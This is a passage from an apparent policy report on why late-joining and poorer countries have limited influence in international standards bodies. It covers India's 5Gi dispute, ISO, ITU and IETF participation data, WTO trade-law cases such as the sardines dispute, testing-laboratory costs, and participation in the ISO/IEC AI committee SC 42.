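
The signal from the phone usually limits the range of a connection, because the phone's transmitter is weak. The phone has to keep its average power low enough that the signal's peaks don't overload the amplifier. The Indian engineers proposed a waveform with smaller peaks, which lets the phone transmit at a higher average power and so reach a more distant mast. 3GPP included it in Release 15, its first 5G specification, but made it optional for phone makers. An operator can't plan its masts around a feature that many of its customers' phones may not have.

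TSDSI responded by making its own standard, 5Gi, which was essentially 3GPP's Release 15 with the Indian waveform and a few other small changes. TSDSI submitted 5Gi to the ITU in July 2019, and the ITU approved it in November 2020 alongside 3GPP's version.

The strongest opposition then came from India's own industry. IEEE ComSoc's *Vodafone Idea to use 5Gi (ITU M.2150-LMLC) in trials* describes a meeting at which the operators Airtel and Jio argued against making 5Gi compulsory. Airtel expected it to make devices more expensive and delay the introduction of 5G. The industry association worried that manufacturers would need a separate production line for India, when the cheapest 5G phone already cost 15,000 rupees (about $200). Samsung, which supplied Jio's 4G network, also wanted a single global standard. Vodafone Idea, the third-largest operator, was willing to try 5Gi once equipment was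 available.

Bhaskar Ramamurthi of IIT Madras, the main proponent of 5Gi, replied that phones would need only minor software changes, and that India was a big enough market to recover the cost quickly. He was probably right about the engineering, given how little 3GPP eventually had to change. But the operators had reason to worry even about a small difference, because somebody would have had to test every phone model for it, and a manufacturer could launch elsewhere first.

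In December 2021 the two sides agreed to merge their standards. 3GPP (2021) endorsed two changes "clarifying" the waveform specification, and TSDSI promised to stop updating 5Gi at the ITU. The changes went into Release 17 in 2022. TSDSI (2022) celebrated this as the first time global wireless standards had included key innovations from India.

The word "clarifying" suggests a more modest result. Karandikar's account is more convincing than IEEE ComSoc's claim that nobody had submitted the Indian proposal to 3GPP for the earlier releases, because 3GPP would hardly have needed to clarify a waveform that wasn't already there. India got a better specification of a waveform that 3GPP had accepted as an option years before. The merger allows phone makers to build longer-range phones, but whether villages benefit depends on how many of them do.

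India's loss here was temporary, if the waveform comes into general use. It had to wait about four years, between Release 15 and Release 17, and pay to develop a standard that it then gave up. Its position first changed because it had an organisation to represent it. India already had a huge mobile market in the 3G years, but this gave it no influence because nobody was making requests on its behalf. That supports Mattli and Büthe, who trace influence to well-organised national bodies. The size of its market probably mattered more later, when a separate Indian standard would have inconvenienced everyone selling phones there.

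### Countries without a large market

China could require its biggest operator to use a domestic standard, and India could at least threaten to. If Ghana announced its own version of 5G, manufacturers would probably stop selling new phones there.

A small population doesn't rule out influence. Sweden and Finland produced Ericsson and Nokia, but they weren't late, since the Nordic countries had a shared mobile system in 1981. South Korea and Taiwan are closer models for a late-joining country. European countries designed GSM without South Korea, which then had its public research institute, ETRI, work with Qualcomm on a different 2G technology, and opened a network in 1996. ETRI, Samsung and LG are now among the 40 largest declarers of 5G patents. Taiwan has about 23 million people and no seat in the ITU, but its chip designer MediaTek and its research institute ITRI could take part in 3GPP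 without a government seat, and both are on the same list.

But both places already had electronics exporters and many engineers, and both are now rich. No smaller country that stayed poor seems to have managed anything similar. Participation has also become more demanding. LexisNexis counts more than 90,000 technical contributions to 5G in 2024, and a ministry with two telecoms engineers can't read even a small part of them. Companies can buy patents instead of inventing them, as Apple did when it acquired nearly 800 families from Intel, but this doesn't help a country without a phone maker to protect.

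Most poor countries will keep paying royalties from one generation to the next, however long they have been members of the ITU. This seemingly permanent disadvantage fails the test because most of these countries can afford a few dollars on each phone, and because lateness isn't the main cause of the cost. Kenya would be paying much the same if it had joined 3GPP when the partnership began in 1998 but had contributed no inventions.

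A small country has a more realistic chance of influencing the ITU's requirements. India's case for the rural test depended largely on knowing how far villages are from their council offices, and a country doesn't need patents or a phone industry to collect such information. Several other countries supported India because they had similar needs. They also benefit, because the waveform is now in the global specification, and an operator in Ghana can use it on any phone whose maker has included it.

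## Why a seat on a committee does not bring influence

Membership of a standards body gives a country the right to take part, but somebody still has to read the drafts, write proposals and defend them. India got its rural 5G test into the ITU's requirements about three years after founding an organisation to argue its case. Few late-joining countries have managed anything similar, although most have belonged to the ITU and ISO for decades.

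### Three committees and one delegate

Between March and June 2025, the World Bank and ISO surveyed the national standards bodies that belong to ISO, and 116 of the 173 replied. The World Bank reports how many ISO and IEC technical committees they took part in during 2024, and how many delegates they sent to ISO committees' plenary meetings:

| Country income | Bodies that replied | Committees: mean | Committees: median | Delegates: mean | Delegates: median |
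|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 24 | 20 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Lower-middle | 28 of 42 | 41 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Upper-middle | 34 of 47 | 125 | 48 | 65 | 5 |
| High | 41 of 60 | 228 | 70 | 525 | 58 |

The means are far above the medians because a few bodies in each group are much more active than the rest. Five of the 13 low-income bodies took part in no committees, and the median body took part in three. For the mean to reach 20, the six most active must have averaged more than 40 each. Participation is also very uneven among high-income countries, whose 41 bodies sent about 21,500 delegates. The busiest 20 must have averaged roughly 1,000 each.

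The median better describes a typical country, while the mean gives a better idea of who attends the meetings. In total, the high-income bodies sent about 180 delegates for each one from a low-income country. The World Bank reports that low-income countries participate in 7 per cent of ISO's technical committees and high-income countries in 84 per cent. These figures seem to be the means divided by ISO's 270 committees. The medians would give about 1 per cent and 26 per cent.

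The real gap is probably wider, because eleven low-income bodies didn't reply, and a body with nobody to send to a committee may also have had nobody to fill in a questionnaire. The survey also measured attendance rather than influence.

ISO's records show that low-income countries make up 13.1 per cent of the countries on food and agriculture committees, close to their share of ISO's membership (24 of 173, or 14 per cent). In information technology, the sector closest to AI, they make up 1.4 per cent. Their membership dates and rights are the same in both sectors, so these don't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that many of them have food exporters and food laboratories, but few have companies that sell computers or software abroad. Information technology committees are also very large, with an average of about 3,200 individual members, 69 per cent of them from industry.

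### How established participants keep their influence

ISO's drafts come from 2,556 working groups, more than three for each committee and subcommittee, so a country on three committees has about ten working groups to follow. If it sends one person to one plenary meeting a year, that person will mostly see texts that others have already argued over. The ITU has the same problem. In a resolution, ITU (2024) acknowledged that developing countries take part more than they used to, but often only in approving and applying standards, not in preparing proposals. ITU (2022) used the same words.

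Each ISO committee also has a secretariat, run by one of the national standards bodies. Its staff track every project and check that the committee follows ISO's rules, so they learn of upcoming work early. If the chair shortens the first ballot on a proposal, a national body with specialists on hand can still respond easily, but one that has to find an expert may miss the vote.

Countries could share the secretariats more widely, but running one is a lot of work. ISO publishes standards three to four months sooner, on average, when the secretariat is in a high-income country. That could be because richer standards bodies have more staff, or because they run committees whose projects are easier to finish.

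Anyone can take part in the IETF, but 80 per cent of its participants in 2024 were from Europe and North America, according to the World Bank. This figure probably comes from the IETF's annual survey rather than a count of all 7,831 participants. In the next survey, 76.5 per cent were from those two regions, 11.2 per cent from Asia, 3.2 per cent from Africa and 3.1 per cent from Latin America, according to the IETF's snapshot of 2025.

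Lack of experience is one barrier. IETF (2025), a survey of participants, reports that people take part for 15 to 20 years before they feel they understand its processes well, so an engineer who started today would reach that point in the 2040s. But the survey went to some 53,000 addresses and only about 1,400 people answered, and those who never became comfortable with the process had probably already left. People can also have influence long before they feel comfortable, as India's engineers did at the ITU.

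Time may be a bigger barrier than experience. Regular IETF participants spent six hours a week on its work in the 2025 survey, down from nine, according to IETF (2026). Six hours is still 15 per cent of a 40-hour week, and somebody has to pay for it. About 64 per cent of respondents worked for companies. IETF participants are supposed to contribute as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, but for the fourth year running respondents gave the claim that they do the lowest score of any about working groups.

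Among ISO delegates from high-income countries, 57 per cent come from the private sector and 13 per cent from the staff of the national standards body. Among those from low-income countries, the shares are 20 and 49 per cent. An official may know the procedure well, but someone who makes the product is more likely to notice that a proposed test would fail half of her factory's output. Her employer also has a reason to send her again the next year.

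Open access alone does little to solve these problems. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, spent several years debating copy protection for online media on a mailing list that anyone could write to without approval. *(Lack Of) Representation of Non Western World in process of creation* (2016) examined the 48 people who wrote about it between 2010 and 2016. None was from Africa, Asia or South America, and North Americans sent about two-thirds of the emails. This was only one debate, so the sample is small.

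### Late arrival or missing employers?

All of these advantages build up with time, but the IETF's attendance records suggest that late arrival explains at most part of the gap. *Global Standards, Local Voices*, by Silva, Silva and colleagues, compiles the attendance lists for almost all of the IETF's first 123 meetings. The first recorded participants from Asia came in 1989 and the first from Latin America in 1991. Over the IETF's whole history, however, Asia accounts for 16.7 per cent of attendees and Latin America and the Caribbean for 1.3 per cent, though about 10 per cent of the records are missing the country. Asia has roughly seven times as many people as Latin America and the Caribbean, but nearly thirteen times as many attendees.

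A two-year delay can hardly have caused a difference that large. The 15 organisations with the most attendees include China's Huawei, Japan's NTT and NEC, and South Korea's ETRI, but none is from Latin America. Latin America's most frequent participants come from universities and the organisations that manage internet names and addresses. Asia's companies and research institutes, some of them also latecomers, could keep sending people.

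### What happened when more countries joined

The 1993 jump in ISO membership comes closest to testing what admission does by itself. Many low- and middle-income countries joined because they expected new world trade rules to encourage international standards. More than thirty years later, the typical low-income member takes part in three committees. The World Bank's membership count includes the cheaper classes of membership. The Bank also gives no committee figures for the 1990s, so participation may have risen from an even lower level.

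About half of ISO's standards date from 2000 or later. Countries that joined in 1993 were already members when work on most of these standards began, so late admission to ISO can't explain why they took so little part. They were late to the work on individual standards, because they usually had no experts in the working group when it wrote the first draft.

*Louder Voices* (2002), by MacLean, Souter and colleagues, investigated the same problem in telecommunications for the British government. It covered the ITU, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and ICANN, and included commissioned case studies of Brazil, India, Nepal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia. MacLean had run the ITU's strategic planning unit for most of the 1990s. The ITU had made a real effort in that decade to strengthen developing countries' participation, but *Louder Voices* found no matching increase in their role in its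 decisions.

The study concluded that the main obstacles to influence were at home. People complained most about weak national policy-making, such as ministries that didn't coordinate and delegations that arrived unprepared. In Tanzania, interviewees were unsure how the country was represented in WTO work on telecoms services. A contributor from the University of Zambia described delegates going to meetings to discuss decisions that others had already made.

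Interviewees said little about money, and several complained that travel grants led to "the wrong people attending meetings for the wrong reasons". However, many of the interviews took place at international meetings, so they left out people who could not get there. People who answered a written questionnaire emphasized cost much more. The study relied on interviews and case studies, and did not count whose proposals succeeded.

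MacLean and colleagues suspected that some rich countries saw wider participation as a source of delay. The World Bank's analysis of ISO standards suggests that the delay is small. Each additional country on a committee is associated with about three more days between a project's start and publication, so twenty more countries would add around two months to a project that typically takes more than two years. This may overstate the effect, because contentious subjects probably attract more countries and take longer anyway.

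Fifteen years later, Souter thought that developing countries had become more vocal in United Nations debates but still had very little part in deciding the internet's technical direction. Meanwhile, the number of international forums had grown enormously. More meetings do not necessarily bring more influence, since each new forum needs another delegate.

### Fellowships, training and remote access

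ITU's *Bridging the Standardization Gap* describes its main programme of help, which has the same name. The programme trains newcomers, runs "contribution clinics" on how to write a proposal before a deadline, and supports regional groups in which countries can agree on a common proposal. These services address the right stage of the process. But its fellowships cover either travel or daily expenses, not both, so a poor ministry still has to pay the rest. Interpreters normally work only at closing plenary sessions, so a delegate with weak English may struggle in the earlier discussions.

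The ITU awarded 318 fellowships between January 2022 and June 2024 and held more than 50 training events over the 2022–2024 study period (ITU, 2024). These figures measure what the programme provided, but the ITU says it also aims for developing countries to make more written contributions and hold more leadership posts. No published evaluation of the ITU's or ISO's assistance seems to count how many of the recipients' proposals ended up in a standard, or how many recipients went on to lead a committee. The ITU announced an evaluation of the programme in August 2026 (ITU, 2026), and its standardisation advisory group has a document on it for a meeting in January 2027.

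Leadership posts alone would be a poor measure of influence. An appendix to the ITU's report for 2022–2024 lists vice-chairs who did not attend their study groups' meetings. A better evaluation would trace a proposal from first draft to published text and record what survived.

Even successful help at the ITU would not extend to the other bodies where much of the standards work now happens. CircleID's *Minding the Gap at the ITU-T* (2013) dismissed the whole effort for this reason, calling the ITU's standards arm a shell that industry had left for dozens of other venues. That description is exaggerated, since the ITU approved more than 900 new and revised texts between 2022 and 2024. But an African delegate who learns the ITU's procedures still has to learn different ones for the IETF or 3GPP.

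The best evidence on results comes from the IETF. From 2006 the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, paid for engineers from developing countries to attend IETF meetings. *Tech Fellows to IETF* (Cowieson, 2016) reviewed the programme's first ten years, in which 193 people received 289 awards. Of the 61 who answered a survey, 51 reported contributing to a total of 49 RFCs, the documents in which the IETF publishes its standards and other technical work. They had co-authored seven of these. For comparison, the IETF published 208 RFCs in 2025.

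Seven documents is a modest result, but the programme's budget was only $150,000 in 2016, and it was originally meant to raise awareness of the IETF. Fewer than a third of the fellows answered, they reported their own contributions, and there is no comparison with similar engineers who got no award. The most important result may be that 63 per cent of respondents had never attended a meeting at their own or an employer's expense, and stopped attending when the fellowship ended.

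Some fellows' employers did have a use for the work. The Internet Society's list for November 2018 includes Lijo Thomas, an engineer at an Indian government research centre, who had written a proposal for networks of low-power devices. The proposal had nearly completed the IETF's review, and a colleague had already built it into working software, which the IETF values highly. The last fellows on the list attended in March 2019, and the programme is on hold.

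Brazil's attendance also rose with travel funding. Silva and colleagues found that it peaked around the years when Brazil's internet steering committee and the Internet Society were paying for travel. Funding was not the only cause, because the peak included a meeting in nearby Buenos Aires, which 23 Brazilians attended in person. A recent Brazilian funding scheme supported 18 of the 25 Brazilians at the first meeting it covered.

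Travel costs matter less now that people can attend online. The IETF made remote attendance free in November 2015, but *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF* (2018) found that the great majority of remote participants over the next two years or so came from North America, Asia and Europe. Most countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have had fewer than five recorded participants since the IETF began. Even with free access, an engineer needs an employer who will let her spend six hours a week on IETF work.

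The European Union also pays its own experts to work on standards, through a programme called StandICT.eu. The programme's *Open Calls* reports 342 fellowships, 243 contributions to new standards and 47 new working groups that fellows helped to start. It doesn't report how many of the contributions the standards bodies accepted. Assistance to poor countries therefore competes with similar spending by rich countries that already have far more experts.

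### Does taking part lead a country to use a standard?

Standards bodies join committees for more than influence. In the World Bank's survey, 62 per cent of those in low-income countries cited influence over the content of standards as a benefit, but 69 per cent cited cooperation with other countries. About half of the bodies in low- and middle-income countries also valued learning about standards they might adopt at home.

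The World Bank compared each country's five best-selling standards with that country's record of helping to develop them. Countries were more likely to adopt standards they had helped to write, and those standards were more likely to be among their five best sellers. If participation causes this, it is in standards bodies' own interest to help poor countries take part. The World Bank makes this argument when it advises governments to support developing countries in writing standards "or risk low uptake".

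The correlation between committee participation and sales of standards doesn't prove that participation increases sales. A country with a large dairy industry will probably join the dairy committee and buy dairy standards, and it would buy them even if its delegate never spoke. Some standards bodies join a committee because they already plan to adopt its standard. The best-selling standards worldwide are general ones, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, which companies in almost any industry can use. If many countries sit on the committees for those standards, participation and sales will correlate even if participation has no effect on sales.

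A fairer test would compare countries that differ mainly in whether they got help to take part. The ITU has more applicants for fellowships than it can fund, so it could compare applicants who narrowly won one with those who narrowly missed out. It could count each group's later proposals and check whether their countries went on to use the standards concerned. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

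## How trade law and testing laboratories extend a standard's reach

A country's exporters may have to meet a standard abroad even if the country never adopts it at home. According to the World Bank (2025), non-tariff measures, such as pesticide limits and labelling rules, now affect 90 per cent of world trade, up from 15 per cent in the late 1990s. Governments base many of these rules on international standards, partly because trade law requires it. Exporters have to prove that they comply, which takes laboratories and inspectors that many poor countries don't have.

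### When a voluntary standard becomes an obligation

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, in force since 1995, distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. A government may regulate products to protect health, safety or the environment, or to prevent deception. But if a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, the government must base the regulation on it or its relevant parts, unless that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve the government's aim, for instance because of the climate. If a regulation follows the standard and has one of the aims the agreement lists, WTO law presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that challenges it has to overcome that presumption.

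Suppose that an international committee with no member from southern Africa writes a test for solar lamps. To pass, a lamp's battery must keep most of its capacity after 500 charges at 25°C. The test could come to bind Malawi in four steps:

1. The committee publishes the test, which nobody has to use.
2. France makes it compulsory for lamps on the French market, and the presumption protects the French rule.
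3. A lamp maker in Malawi has to pass the test to sell in France. Its batteries cost more because they can survive a hot tin-roofed house, but the test gives it no credit for that.
4. Malawi decides to regulate lamps at home, and the agreement requires it to start from the same test. If it prefers a test at 40°C, and the change could significantly affect trade, it has to notify other WTO members, give them time to comment (normally 60 days) and explain itself if they ask.

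Malawi would probably succeed if it argued that its heat justified departing from a standard, since the agreement lists climate as a valid reason. But a ministry with few engineers and even fewer trade lawyers may well copy the standard instead.

The agreement also says that other members should not expect developing countries to use international standards, including test methods, that don't suit their "development, financial and trade needs". The WTO committee that oversees the agreement can grant developing countries temporary exceptions. Members must do what they reasonably can to make it easier for these countries to take part in standards bodies, and to get those bodies to consider writing standards for products that matter to them. Members must also provide technical help on request, though only on "mutually agreed terms".

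These provisions are more useful to Malawi as a regulator than as an exporter. Malawi doesn't have to require the lamp test at home, but its lamp maker must still comply with French law to sell in France. France only has to take account of developing countries' needs and leave a reasonable interval before its rule takes effect. The promise of help is also hard to enforce. In 2015, twenty years after the agreement came into force, the committee was still reaffirming "the need to review the effectiveness" of technical assistance.

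The agreement doesn't cover services or the specifications governments write for their own purchases, and it gives exporters little help when a supermarket insists on a private certificate. A separate agreement covers food safety and animal and plant health.

### Which standards count as international

The TBT Agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but it doesn't list the bodies that qualify. In 2000 the TBT Committee, on which every member sits, added six principles: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and a "development dimension" (WTO, *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995*, 2017).

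Openness means that any member's standards body can join without discrimination and take part at every stage, from the first proposal to the final vote. Consensus means that procedures should seek to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Under the development dimension, a process is impartial and open only if developing countries "are not excluded de facto" from it.

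The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, applied the openness principle in 2012 in US – Tuna II. The United States refused the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna from boats that had set their nets around dolphins in the eastern Pacific. Mexico's fleet followed a regional agreement, the AIDCP, which allowed this method as long as observers saw no dolphins killed or seriously injured. Mexico argued that the AIDCP's definition was an international standard, and that the United States should have based its rules on it.

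The Appellate Body disagreed because of how the AIDCP treated latecomers. Countries that fished in the area while the agreement was open for signature could join freely, but the existing parties had to agree by consensus to invite any country that came later. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the judges said this would be true only if any country that expressed interest was invited automatically, which Mexico had not shown. A network of AI evaluation bodies that chose its own members could fail for the same reason.

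Under WTO law, a body that closes its membership after the founders have joined can't produce international standards. The penalty is mild, because governments can still write the body's texts into law if the result isn't discriminatory or needlessly restrictive. They just have no duty to use those texts and get no presumption in their favour if they do. In this case the rule also protected the United States against a developing country.

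The openness rule does much less for a country that is allowed to join but can't afford to take part. ISO is plainly open, yet its typical low-income member sits on only three committees. The Appellate Body warned against disadvantages that exist in practice as well as in law, but it was discussing the conditions for joining. No WTO ruling seems to have rejected a standard because poor countries took no part in writing it. Such a ruling would put many of ISO's information technology standards in doubt.

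Standards bodies still have some legal reason to want wide participation. Another condition for an international standard is that WTO members "recognize" the work of the standards body that developed it. The WTO's Appellate Body said this recognition is more likely when more countries help to develop the standard.

### How Peru used a common standard against the EU

International standards can also restrain a powerful importer. In 1989 the European Communities, now the EU, allowed companies to sell only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, as preserved sardines. This species lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exports a related fish from the eastern Pacific, *Sardinops sagax*, which its exporters could not call a sardine in Europe.

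Peru's case relied on a standard that the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of two United Nations agencies, had adopted in 1978. The standard covers 21 species of fish. It reserves the plain name "sardines" for the European species, but allows the others to be called "X sardines", where X is a country, a region, the species or its common name. The name "Peruvian sardines" would therefore have met the standard.

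In its report on the case, the WTO's *European Communities* (2002), the Appellate Body rejected three of the EU's main defences:

- The EU argued that its rule was older than the WTO agreement. The judges held that the duty to use international standards also covers regulations already in force. The panel that first heard the case had pointed out that governments could otherwise escape a standard by regulating before it appeared.
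- The EU argued that a standard had to be adopted by consensus to count. The judges found no such requirement in the WTO's definition, and the EU had not shown that consensus was missing.
- The EU argued that the Codex standard covered different products from its own rule. The judges thought the two overlapped enough for the standard to be relevant.

They also agreed that the Codex standard was not an ineffective or inappropriate way to meet the EU's aims, according to the US Trade Representative's *Trade Description of Sardines*.

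The first two rulings helped Peru, but they could easily work against another latecomer. A new international standard can undermine a poor country's older law, and a country that voted against a standard may still have to use it.

The EU changed its rule in July 2003, and the two sides settled later that month. The new rule, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1181/2003* (2003), gave Peru slightly less than the Codex standard had offered. Companies could sell the other species as "sardines" followed by the scientific name, but the Commission considered geographical names alone "not sufficiently distinctive". A tin could therefore say "sardines *Sardinops sagax*" but not just "Peruvian sardines".

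The case was still a success for Peru. Peru had far less economic power than the EU, and Krasner's theory would not predict that the EU would give way. Without the Codex standard, Peru would have had to rely on broader claims, such as discrimination, which the panel never needed to decide. But this is only one case, and the legal victory doesn't show how many more tins Peru sold. Peru also needed a government able to pursue a dispute for two years.

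A similar country might find it harder now because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can stall the ruling by appealing, unless both sides have agreed to a substitute procedure.

The Codex standard helped Peru in 2002 because the EU had departed from the wording agreed in 1978. If that wording had reserved every use of the word "sardines" for the European fish, the presumption would have protected the EU instead. Common standards also do not restrain every importer. The World Bank finds that high-income countries set stricter limits on pesticide residues than Codex does, and that developing countries' exporters face stricter limits abroad than at home.

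### From a test method to an accepted certificate

A Malawian lamp can meet every French requirement and still be unsaleable in France if nobody has proved that it does. The process of proving this is called conformity assessment, and it covers testing, inspection, certification and accreditation.

The chain begins with a measurement institute, which calibrates the Malawian laboratory's thermometer against a reference that traces back to international units, so that it agrees with one in Paris. The laboratory then charges and discharges the battery exactly as the standard describes. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent, which the World Bank calls "checking those who check". A certification body uses the test results, and perhaps a factory visit, to issue a certificate. Finally, the French regulator has to accept that certificate. Management systems, including those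 for AI, go through much the same chain, with auditors in place of laboratories.

One missing link can make the others nearly useless. If Malawi has a good laboratory but France doesn't recognize the body that accredited it, the lamp maker has to send samples to a foreign laboratory and pay for a second test. If the lamp fails, the maker has to redesign it and send more samples. A rival near an accepted laboratory could redesign and retest in days, and ask the engineers there what went wrong.

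Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. The agreement treats a laboratory's accreditation to international standards as evidence of its competence. It encourages governments to negotiate recognition of each other's results but doesn't require them to reach a deal.

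The WTO committee lists six ways in which an exporter's proof can gain acceptance:

- Two governments agree to accept each other's results.
- Laboratories or certification bodies in different countries make their own arrangements.
- Accreditation bodies join a network whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent.
- The importing government designates particular bodies, which can be abroad.
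- The importing government accepts foreign results without asking for anything in return.
- The manufacturer declares that its product complies and takes responsibility if it doesn't.

A supplier's own declaration that its product meets the standard is probably the easiest form of proof for a small exporter, because it needs no outside certificate. But regulators rely on such declarations mainly where they can inspect goods on sale and punish false ones, and a careful manufacturer would still want laboratory results before signing.

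Countries also need laboratories to check imports. Srivastava and Mainwaring note that some poor countries want more control over their markets because of substandard and counterfeit goods. Writing the international lamp test into law will do little if nobody in the country can test a lamp. The World Bank warns that copying strict standards without the capacity to comply leads to uneven enforcement, corruption and markets with few sellers. It advises countries at an early stage to adapt international standards to local conditions and move towards the full versions later. The WTO's provisions for developing countries allow this.

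### What compliance costs, and what firms gain

Complying with the EU's Medical Device Regulation can cost a Pakistani maker of surgical instruments up to €200,000 in the first year, according to the World Bank. That would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of €20 million, but 20 per cent for one with sales of €1 million. Much of the cost doesn't depend on how many instruments a company sells, so small companies are the most likely to stop selling to the EU.

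In East Africa, audits for a voluntary sustainability standard cost small coffee and cocoa businesses between $2,000 and $15,000. Improving their social and environmental practices enough to pass can cost as much as $12,000 more. A second certificate may not be much cheaper than the first, because fewer than half the criteria overlap between two standards for the same crop. Many small businesses have to choose between paying for several certificates and selling to a single market.

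In World Bank surveys, companies that adopt voluntary international standards have higher sales than those that don't, and the difference is largest in lower-income countries. A plausible reason is that a foreign buyer who knows nothing about a factory in Lilongwe can rely on its certificate, while a German factory may already have a reputation and need the certificate less.

But the difference could arise even if certificates had no effect, because well-run companies with foreign customers are more likely to seek certification and would probably sell more anyway. This bias may be strongest in poor countries, where the cost puts off all but the most successful companies. A certified factory in Malawi may be far less typical of local factories than one in Germany. The surveys are therefore good evidence that certification is compatible with growth, but weak evidence of how much an average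 company would gain from it.

The surveys also leave out what happens to companies that can't comply. The World Bank reports that technical regulations can increase demand for exports, perhaps because buyers trust the products more, but that developed countries tend to benefit. Studies of developing countries typically find that these regulations reduce their trade. Both findings can be true if certified companies expand while a larger number of uncertified ones lose foreign customers.

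### Missing committee members or missing laboratories

The Malawian lamp maker's costs have different causes, so different remedies would reduce them:

| Cost to the lamp maker | Would a seat on the committee have helped? | Would an accredited laboratory at home help? |
|---|---|---|
| The test ignores how batteries age in the heat | Yes, if Malawi had persuaded the others | No |
| Redesigning a lamp that fails | Only if a better test would have passed it | A little, because the maker could test early versions cheaply |
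| Shipping samples and paying foreign laboratories | No | Yes, mostly |
| France rejects certificates from Malawi | No | Only if France trusts the accreditation |

Taking part in drafting a standard affects what a company has to prove to meet it. For an ordinary product with a sensible test, though, being left out of drafting is probably a smaller problem than the cost of laboratory testing. The sardines dispute was an exception because it was about wording, so no laboratory could have settled it.

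Helping to draft ISO standards would have made only a limited difference for Pakistan, because a seat on an ISO committee carries no vote on EU regulations. More laboratories in Pakistan would reduce only part of the cost of compliance, since manufacturers would still have to document their designs and production and, for many devices, get approval from a certifier that the EU accepts.

Most countries can remedy a shortage of laboratories, at a cost, however late they joined a standards body, although very small or poor ones may never have enough products to keep a laboratory busy. A laboratory that costs $500,000 a year to run and tests 100 products must earn $5,000 per product to cover its costs. If five countries share it and send 500 products, it needs only $1,000 per product, provided that the running costs stay about the same. The World Bank accordingly advises governments to focus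 on whether testing is available rather than where it is done, and Srivastava and Mainwaring also recommend regional cooperation. Recognition is harder to obtain because it depends on what foreign regulators decide.

Governments don't always have an incentive to share testing laboratories. National standards bodies in poorer countries tend to provide more testing and certification services than those in rich countries, and the World Bank thinks they depend too much on the fees. A body that depends on fees may prefer to require tests in its own laboratory rather than accept cheaper ones done across the border. Its staff also have less time to read draft ISO standards.

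A shortage of laboratories can also weaken a country's position when standards are drafted. If Malawian engineers had measured how quickly lamp batteries fail at 40°C, they would have had a strong case for changing the test, much as India's figures on the distances between villages supported its case for rural 5G. Without a laboratory, they could tell the committee that the test was wrong for their climate but could not support the claim with measurements.

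## Who writes AI safety and evaluation standards

The AI equivalent of the solar lamp test is an evaluation, which consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the system and a rule for scoring its answers. Malawi's engineers would know which committee to approach about lamps, but no single committee is responsible for AI evaluation. Formal standards bodies, government institutes, companies and private consortia all write evaluation methods, while some of the best-attended international forums on AI do not write any.

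| Venue | Who takes part | Does it write test methods? | What gives its output force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee SC 42 | National standards bodies | Yes, but few for large language models | Contracts, certificates and laws that refer to it |
| European committee JTC 21 | European standards bodies | Partly | The EU AI Act |
| CAISI | US government | Yes | Voluntary use |
| International evaluation network | Nine countries and the EU | Yes | Voluntary use |
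| AI companies and private evaluators | Their own staff and partners | Yes | Companies already use the methods |
| ITU | Governments and companies | Mainly for AI in telecoms networks | Voluntary use, unless a law refers to it |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Appointed experts; all UN members | No | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state | Apparently not yet | None yet |

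### The ISO and IEC committee

ISO and IEC created SC 42, their joint committee on AI, in 2017. The American standards institute, ANSI, runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, will chair it until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and companies can be certified for following it. Other SC 42 standards define terms or give guidance on risk.

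SC 42 has also written some test methods, including one from 2022 for classifiers, systems that sort things into categories, such as job applications into "interview" and "reject". An evaluator compares the system's label for each application with the correct one and counts the errors. But a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes text, and a question can have many good answers. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using bias in language models as a case study. They doubt that many existing standards apply well to these models, because the people who wrote them mostly had classifiers in mind. Drafts that Potter lists deal with human oversight, ethics and a revised quality model, so they probably won't fill this gap.

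The committee has grown quickly. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 22 participating members in its early days, and ISO counted 31 in December 2020. Roberts and Ziosi give the figure as 45, plus 25 observers. What seems to be a slightly older list names 41 participating members:

| Country income | ISO members | On the SC 42 list | Share taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| Lower-middle | 42 | 4 | 10% |
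| Upper-middle | 47 | 6 | 13% |
| High | 60 | 28 | 47% |

The three low-income members are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda. They make up 7 per cent of the list, compared with 1.4 per cent for ISO's information technology committees as a whole. SC 42 is unusually broad by this measure, and one expert told Roberts and Ziosi that it was the most diverse standards work they had been involved in. But interviewees also said that richer countries sent much larger and more active delegations, and that members from the Global South often abstained.

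Countries also have some reason to join SC 42 just for appearances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries' AI policies, includes participating membership of SC 42 among its criteria, along with whether a country has published its own AI standards. A government can meet the membership criterion without submitting any comments.

Few people from poorer countries lead the work. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), listed 13 convenors of SC 42's working groups, of whom 11 came from high-income countries and the other two from China and South Africa. None of SC 42's first fifteen plenary meetings took place in Africa or Latin America, although the fifteenth was in Delhi, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026). The parent committee's membership is narrower still. It had 25 participating members at its May 2026 plenary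 in São Paulo, and its list included only two African countries, Nigeria and South Africa, and no low-income countries.

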